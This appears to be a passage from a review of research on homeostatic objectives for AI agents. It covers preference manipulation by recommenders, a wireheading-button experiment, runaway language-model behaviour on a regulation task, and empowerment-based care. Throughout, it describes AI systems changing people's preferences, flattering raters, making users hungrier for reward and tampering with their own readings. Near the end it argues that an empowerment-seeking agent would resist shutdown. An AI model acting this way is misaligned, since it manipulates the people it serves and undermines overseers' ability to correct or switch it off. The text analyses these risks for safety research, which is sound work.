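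More data of the same kind won't correct this mistake, because it would only improve the observer's estimate of an average that doesn't describe any of the portions. The observer needs a model in which the value of food depends on a hidden internal state, and it has to estimate that state as well as the person's tastes.

Suppose the observer knows how food reduces her drive but thinks her deficit is equally likely to be 20 or 0. It also knows that she accepts a portion 90% of the time if it would help her and 10% of the time if it wouldn't. She accepts the first portion. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she started with a deficit of 20 is now 90%.

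A second portion is worth +100 if she did and −300 if she didn't, so its expected value is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−300) = 60

The observer offers it and she accepts again, which raises the chance to about 99%. But a third portion would be worth −100 if she started hungry and −500 if she didn't, so the observer stops. It infers from her two acceptances that she has had enough, whereas a fixed-value observer would become more likely to serve her again.

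In practice the observer rarely knows this much. If it sees only that she eats two portions, it can't tell whether she has a small appetite or had a late breakfast. Watching her eat after gaps of different lengths would help separate her usual appetite from her present hunger. Anticipation makes this harder, because someone who takes a third portion before a long journey may be deliberately eating for later.

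Recommender systems, which choose the videos or songs a person sees next, face the same problem. In a *satiation model*, the value of each kind of item falls when the system shows it and recovers while the system shows something else. Suppose a fresh cooking video is worth 10 to a viewer and a fresh news video 7. Each video lowers the value of its kind by 4, and half of all lost value returns overnight. A system that assumed fixed values of 10 and 7 would show her cooking every day, and the value of cooking would fall to 8, then 7, and settle at 6. If the system alternated cooking and news, the average value would settle at about 7.2.

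A falling value can also mean that she has permanently lost interest in cooking. A few weeks without cooking videos would distinguish satiation from a real change of taste, because only satiation wears off.

An agent that understands satiation can also exploit it. Suppose a meal service is rewarded for the value of every portion it serves but not penalised for the customer's hunger beforehand. If her deficit is 20, two portions earn it a reward of 400. If it delays the meal until her deficit is 30, three portions earn 500 + 300 + 100 = 900. The service therefore has an incentive to make her hungrier, even though it has learned her needs correctly.

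### Moving the person's set point

An agent can reduce the gap between what a person has and what she wants by changing what she wants. Suppose it heats a flat whose owner likes 22°C, but the heater can reach only 20°C, so the squared error is 4 every day. The agent could also persuade her to like 20°C, with a one-time penalty of 30 for annoying her. After eight days, the total penalty from heating alone is 32, so an agent that plans more than a week ahead will persuade her.

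The bounded objective does not prevent the agent from reducing the error by moving the set point instead of the temperature.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem with a model in which the AI's actions can change how a person judges outcomes. In their main example, the AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video scores −100 because Bob doesn't want it, but later ones score +100 because by then he does. An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they come has a positive total by the third video.

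They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible states, where the AI can move the person from the first to the second but not back. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead and maximises the person's reactions will always make the change. In the flat, the averages are 0 with persuasion and −4 without it.

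Planning only a short way ahead doesn't reliably prevent such influence. An AI that considers only the next click gains nothing by spending weeks changing somebody's opinions, but it can gain by showing clickbait, because the later loss of trust doesn't count against it. Carroll and colleagues say this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

The underlying difficulty is that the person before the change and the person after it may disagree about whether it was good, and the designer has to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

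| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | The AI gains even more, because earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The AI may resist changes of mind, or leave the later person miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them to improve on this, and may still influence them |
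| The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait, and a less useful AI |
| One version of the person that the designer selects | Somebody has to select it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must prefer the AI to its absence | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

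Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time roughly follow the first of these options, because people click according to what they want at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles the second. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so the model can score well by flattering them or hiding information.

Scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences can fail, even though it seems safe because changing those preferences later can't improve the score. In one of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition gets him to become one. He then hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

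The paper's proposal combines the last row of the table with a rule against choosing a plan if another is better for some versions of the person and worse for none. This works well in the flat example. Suppose the flat would be 15°C without the agent, and the owner, who likes 22°C, could come to like 20°C instead. Heating to 20°C reduces the squared error from 49 to 4 by her current preference and from 25 to 0 by the possible one, so both versions of her approve. Persuading her to like 20°C would annoy her without making the room better by either standard, so the agent heats the flat and doesn't try to change her preferences.

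But this rule gives a veto to every version of her that she *could* become. If enough persuasion could make her like 10°C, that version of her would prefer an unheated flat at 15°C to a heated one at 20°C, so the agent would have to leave the heating off. A more persuasive agent may therefore be able to do less for her, even if it never tries to persuade her of anything.

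## How artificial agents behave when given set points

Arguments about how to specify an objective usually concern which behaviour would be optimal under it. A trained agent may never find that behaviour, and a language model may drift away from instructions it seemed to understand. In several recent experiments, researchers gave artificial agents set points and recorded how the agents behaved.

### A button that resets every need

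In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on DoorKey, a small computer puzzle in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. A quick solution earns almost 1 point, and one that takes all 640 steps earns 0.1.

The agents also had three needs: to see new parts of the puzzle, to pick things up, and to open or close doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew a little every step and had a set point of zero. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the agent earned a reward whenever the drive fell. For example, picking up the key cut the second need from 0.5 to 0 and earned a reward of 0.25. Meeting the needs brought the agent closer to the goal, so they worked as hints.

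Metoyer gave the agent seven actions, one of which normally did nothing. In half of the main runs, that action became a button that set all three needs to zero. Each run trained a new agent for two million steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training. Across four settings, which differed in how fast the needs grew and in one detail of the training, agents solved the puzzle in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it.

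Metoyer tried more variations in one of these settings, and some of them in a second puzzle, KeyCorridor:

| What the agent had | DoorKey runs solved | KeyCorridor runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| No needs, only the reward for the puzzle | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Needs, no button | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Needs and a free button | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Needs and a button costing 0.01 a press | 3 of 20 | not tested |
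| Needs and a button costing 0.1 a press | 20 of 20 | not tested |
| Needs and a button costing 1 a press | 20 of 20 | not tested |

Even with the button available, an agent could earn more by solving the puzzle than by ignoring it. The drive can't fall below zero, so by the telescoping sum from earlier, an agent can earn at most 0.75 from its needs, however often it presses the button, and an agent that fails the puzzle can earn no more than that in total. An agent that presses once and then takes a typical shortest route of 17 steps earns about 1.7 before discounting. After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle and found that, with the button available, every layout had a solution worth at least 1.462 even with discounting. In the best solutions, the agent pressed the button once or twice and then reached the goal.

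So the objective had a good optimum, but the agents failed to learn it. In DoorKey they ended up receiving a reward of about 0.7 per attempt, nearly the most they could get from their needs but less than half of what they would have received by solving the task.

The agents mostly did not press the button compulsively. An agent that chose among its seven actions at random would press it on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when needs grew faster. In one setting, agents whose button did nothing pressed it on 8.1% of steps and solved the puzzle in all 20 runs. Agents whose button worked pressed it on 9.6% of steps and solved the puzzle in none of 20 runs, and their other choices also stayed close to random. Metoyer calls this wireheading, but the agents did not give up the puzzle for the button, because almost all of them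 never learned to solve it.

Metoyer offers an explanation that the experiments did not test. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in 640 steps, which is probably enough to keep its needs low, so it stops learning about the key and the door from them. If needs grow by 1/160 a step and the agent pressed the button ten steps ago, picking up the key earns a reward of about 0.004 instead of 0.25.

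The loss of these hints can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no needs at all solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs and KeyCorridor in all 20. The frequent small rewards for pressing the button may also make it harder for agents to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal.

### A price on the button, and some failed predictions

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, every run solved DoorKey, although the agents learned more slowly than without the button and 7 of the 20 still pressed it at least once per attempt. Metoyer had calculated, on a simplified grid, that pressing stops being worthwhile above a penalty of about 0.011, but expected the agents to keep pressing beyond that point and predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed at 0.1.

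This is encouraging for designers who want to restrain an agent with small penalties. However, Metoyer had built the button and so knew which action to penalise. A designer who doesn't know how an agent might tamper with its readings can't set a penalty for it.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of tests, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. One failed hypothesis was that agents would hurry if their needs grew back. Agents with growing needs first solved DoorKey after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew. The needs seem to have helped because the agent received one reward for the key and one for the door, not because it had to meet the needs repeatedly.

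Other failed predictions were about agents that kept dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the same need. This happened in 18 of 20 DoorKey runs at one of the faster growth rates, and it reduced the agents' reward because their other two needs stayed near the maximum. Using a formula for how tempting the habit should be, Metoyer predicted that at most 2 of 10 agents would fall into it if they discounted the future more heavily, but 7 did. Metoyer also expected the habit in 12 of 20 KeyCorridor runs at the fastest growth rate, but it lasted in none. In DoorKey, it disappeared when Metoyer turned off a step in training that rescales the learning signal.

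These failures make it hard to predict from an objective alone which bad habits an agent will learn. They also limit how far the main result applies to other agents. That result comes from a single-author preprint that used two puzzles and one learning algorithm, PPO, with almost the same settings throughout. An algorithm that explored differently might find the solution that PPO missed.

### Language models with one target and with two

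Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can hold a variable in a simulated body near a target. At each step the variable changed at random by between −5 and +3, and the model chose how much to eat. The model could raise the variable by eating but could not lower it, so after overeating it had to wait for the variable to fall. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps and could always see the full history of its actions and their results.

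After each step the model received three separate rewards, with no total:

- 1 point for each unit it ate
- a penalty of 10 points for each unit below the target, if the variable was more than 10 units below it
- the same penalty for each unit above the target, if it was more than 10 units above it

Because the model earns points for eating, this task is not pure homeostasis. There is no penalty within 10 units of the target, so to maximise its total, a model should keep the variable towards the top of that range. It should not go much further, because a unit eaten beyond the range earns 1 point once but loses 10 points on every later step until the variable comes down.

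Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini mostly succeeded at regulating one variable. With two independent variables, both sometimes pushed one far beyond its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini controlled both variables well at first, but at step 42 it began consuming too much for the second, which finished 227 units above its target. In another, it increased its consumption for one variable five units at a time until it reached 325 units per step. That variable ended almost 11,000 units above its target, where the penalty was about 110,000 points per step.

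Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures resemble the behaviour of a runaway optimiser. They do, but a system that maximised total reward would have stopped eating. The models might have been maximising only the reward for eating, which has no upper limit. But they mostly behaved well in the trials with one variable, which included the same reward, so it can't be the only cause.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider the explanation that the models copied their own earlier answers. Near the end of the second trial, GPT-4o mini chose portions of 310, 315, 320 and 325, which looks more like continuing a number series than pursuing food. Researchers could test this by hiding the model's past actions and showing it only the current levels, which are all it needs to do well. If the runaway eating disappeared, copying would be the better explanation.

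A related test checked whether diminishing returns would keep a model's efforts balanced, as Pihlakas had proposed for goods with no natural upper limit. The model divided 10 units a step between two resources. Its reward for each was the rise in the logarithm of the total collected, with a penalty if the totals were far apart. The instructions included a hint that balance was beneficial. In one trial, GPT-4o mini started with an even split but shifted one unit at a time towards the second resource, and from the sixth step gave it all 10 units. By the end it had 125 units of the first resource and 1,105 of the second. Its last 10 units earned about 0.9 points, but would have earned about 7.7 if it had put them into the neglected resource.

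A well-shaped reward doesn't produce balanced behaviour if the agent doesn't respond to it. These models only read the points they received and were not trained on them, so the experiment can't show what a model would do if developers trained it on rewards of this shape. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest such training as a possible remedy.

We also can't tell from these results how common the problem is. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the failures partly by reading the logs and labelling patterns by hand, and they don't report how often each occurred. Both models date from 2024, and far more capable models have since replaced them. Repeating the tests on current models would cost little. Until somebody does, the results are best read as a warning that a model can control one variable for 100 steps and still fail with two.

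Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö have also proposed gridworld benchmarks, in which agents move around a simple map and pursue homeostatic and other bounded objectives. The benchmarks include cases where several agents share resources. Pihlakas and Kuriakose think early comparisons on these benchmarks may point to weaknesses that language models and ordinary reinforcement learning agents partly share.

### Set points that move with the food supply

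In all these experiments the targets stayed fixed. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, asked whether simulated animals live longer if their set points can move. Each simulation contained six animals that needed energy and social contact, and Khan compared three kinds:

- Homeostatic animals had fixed set points of 0.7 for energy and 0.8 for contact.
- Allostatic animals had a stress signal, modelled on the hormone cortisol. It rose when their deficits were large and they could see little food or company, and as it rose it lowered their energy set point, to as little as 0.5.
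- Social allostatic animals also had a signal modelled on oxytocin. It rose when they groomed each other, and it made them harder to stress and less sensitive to differences in rank.

Khan tested the agents in three worlds. One always contained four items of food. In another, the supply fell gradually from four items to one and rose again. In the harshest, it switched abruptly between four items and one. Each combination ran 24 times for up to 30,000 steps.

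On average, allostatic animals lived about 13% longer than homeostatic ones, though the uncertainty range runs from almost nothing to 26%. Social allostatic animals lived about 29% longer than homeostatic ones. The advantages were larger in the less stable worlds.

Khan also measured how far the animals were from their set points. The social animals stayed closer than the homeostatic ones, but the difference between allostatic and homeostatic animals was not statistically significant. Lifespan is the better measure, because an animal with a movable set point can reduce its error without eating. If its energy is 0.5, lowering the set point from 0.7 to 0.5 removes the error but leaves the animal just as close to starvation.

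It is less clear why a lower set point would help an animal survive. One possibility is that each animal eats less when food is scarce and leaves more for the other five. If so, an animal living alone should gain nothing from a lower set point. Another possibility is that 0.7 was too high for these worlds, in which case homeostatic animals with a lower fixed set point would do just as well. Khan's comparison can't rule this out because all the homeostatic animals had the same set points.

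The simulation is also a weak test of anticipation. The stress signal responds to the animal's current deficits and to the food and company it can see. It accumulates these over time, so it forecasts only in the limited sense that the earlier integral controller did. The simulation imposed no penalty on animals for changing their set points. Khan acknowledges this omission, which matters because, according to the theory of allostatic load, constant adjustment wears the body down.

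### What a forager's network contains

Khan wrote the rule for moving the set point into the program. Hayes (2026), in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, instead looked for anticipation that agents had learned. The agents searched a 7 × 7 grid for three items of food, avoided three threats and had to keep their energy up for 40 steps. They received only noisy directions to the nearest food and threat, so they needed some memory. Some had recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and others had spiking networks, which imitate the pulses of real neurons.

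Hayes trained classifiers to predict an agent's later success from the early activity in its network. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.80. But on average the classifiers did almost as well with only the agent's observations (0.757) as with its internal activity (0.760), so these scores don't show that the agents look ahead. Some trials may start easier than others, for example because there is food nearby, and a classifier could detect this without the agent predicting anything.

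Hayes could also detect low energy from the networks' activity, with a score of about 0.93 even after removing the variables that explicitly represent energy. This is not very surprising, because every agent receives its energy level as an input. Predictions of particular events in the next five steps, such as finding food or meeting a threat, scored only between 0.58 and 0.65.

Interfering with the trained agents gives better evidence of what they rely on. When Hayes erased their fading record of recent observations, their success rate fell by 31 percentage points on average, so they do use memory. Hayes also switched off the mechanism that adjusts a spiking network to the agent's energy, the part of the design closest to allostasis. This had smaller effects, which varied between networks, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the agents succeed because they regulate energy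 in advance.

### Agents that share each other's needs

An agent that regulates only itself has no obvious reason to look after others. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) studied what would give it one, using a simulation based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh.

Only one of the two simulated agents can reach the food. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 0.1 probability of becoming low on each step unless the agent eats, and the trial ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps. On each step, the agent with the food either eats or passes food to its partner. Its drive is about 0.05 when its own energy is high and 3.0 when it is low.

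An agent with only its own drive rarely passed any food to its partner. Letting it see its partner's energy made no difference. It learned to share only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own.

When the agent's energy is high and its partner's is low, passing food reduces the partner's drive by about 2.9, and half of that, about 1.5, counts for the agent. By not eating, the agent accepts a 10% chance that its own drive will rise by 2.9, an expected increase of about 0.3, so it does better by sharing. If both are hungry, eating is worth 2.9 to the agent and passing only 1.5, so it feeds itself first.

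Agents that shared their partner's drive but couldn't see the partner's energy passed food indiscriminately. Those that could also see it passed food more often when the partner needed it. Yoshida and Man found the same need for a shared drive in two larger worlds, where agents had to carry food to their partners. In one of these worlds, an agent could be too weak to move until its partner fed it.

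In these tests the agent received its partner's exact hunger level as input. Yoshida and Man then had the agent infer this from the partner's expression, five numbers that depended on the partner's energy. The agent learned how its own expression related to its own hunger and applied the same relation to its partner. In one world, trials averaged about 2,100 to 2,800 steps when the agent shared the drive it had inferred, and about 350 when it only observed the partner.

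This worked because both agents produced their expressions in the same way. A machine caring for a person could not learn what human faces mean by studying itself. If it judged her distress by her expression, it could also reduce its drive by making her look content, just as Metoyer's agents could reduce their needs without touching the key. The simulated agents could change a partner's expression only by feeding the partner.

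### Whether self-maintenance leads to care

Yoshida and Man's agents helped because the researchers had built another agent's needs into the helpers' drive. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, hope that care could arise without this. They propose building agents that are vulnerable, in that damage makes it harder for them to look after themselves, and mortal, in that they cannot recover from some states.

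They argue that such an agent has to keep itself within safe limits, and that the best way to do so over a long period is to keep many possible futures open. They call this capacity to influence the future *empowerment*. Other agents can help it reach futures it could not reach alone, so it has a reason to protect those agents and their capacity to act. It may also come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself, since the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends partly on what it can predict and coordinate with.

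This is an argument with an outline of how to test it, and the experiment by Yoshida and Man doesn't settle it either way. The agent with the food didn't learn to share until the researchers coupled the two agents' drives, even though the trial ended for both if its partner starved. That seems to count against the argument, but Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind an agent that strongly prefers to keep going, and this agent's reward gave it almost no reason to prolong its life. When its energy was high, its drive was already down to 0.05, and living longer couldn't reduce it by more than that.

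That preference is also the main danger of their proposal. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that empowerment includes a drive for self-preservation and that an agent may gain in the short term by restricting others. They argue that such restriction often backfires, because cooperation makes more futures possible for everyone. This is plausible for agents that need one another, but much less reassuring when a machine can manage without people, or when a person wants to switch it off. By their definition, an agent that can no longer act has no empowerment, so it has a strong reason to prevent a permanent shutdown, and it could resist the person attempting one even if it sincerely cared for everyone else.

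A designer could avoid some of this danger by coupling an agent's drive to people's needs, as Yoshida and Man did, without giving it any stake in its own survival. But the agent may still resist shutdown so that it can keep meeting those needs, as the agent heating the fish tank had reason to do.

None of the simulations described here included an off switch, though one would be easy to add. In Yoshida and Man's simulation, the partner could have a switch that turns off the agent with the food. Researchers could then reward that agent for surviving and vary how often the partner uses the switch. If the agent feeds partners that never use the switch but not those that sometimes do, its care for others depends on whether they threaten its survival.
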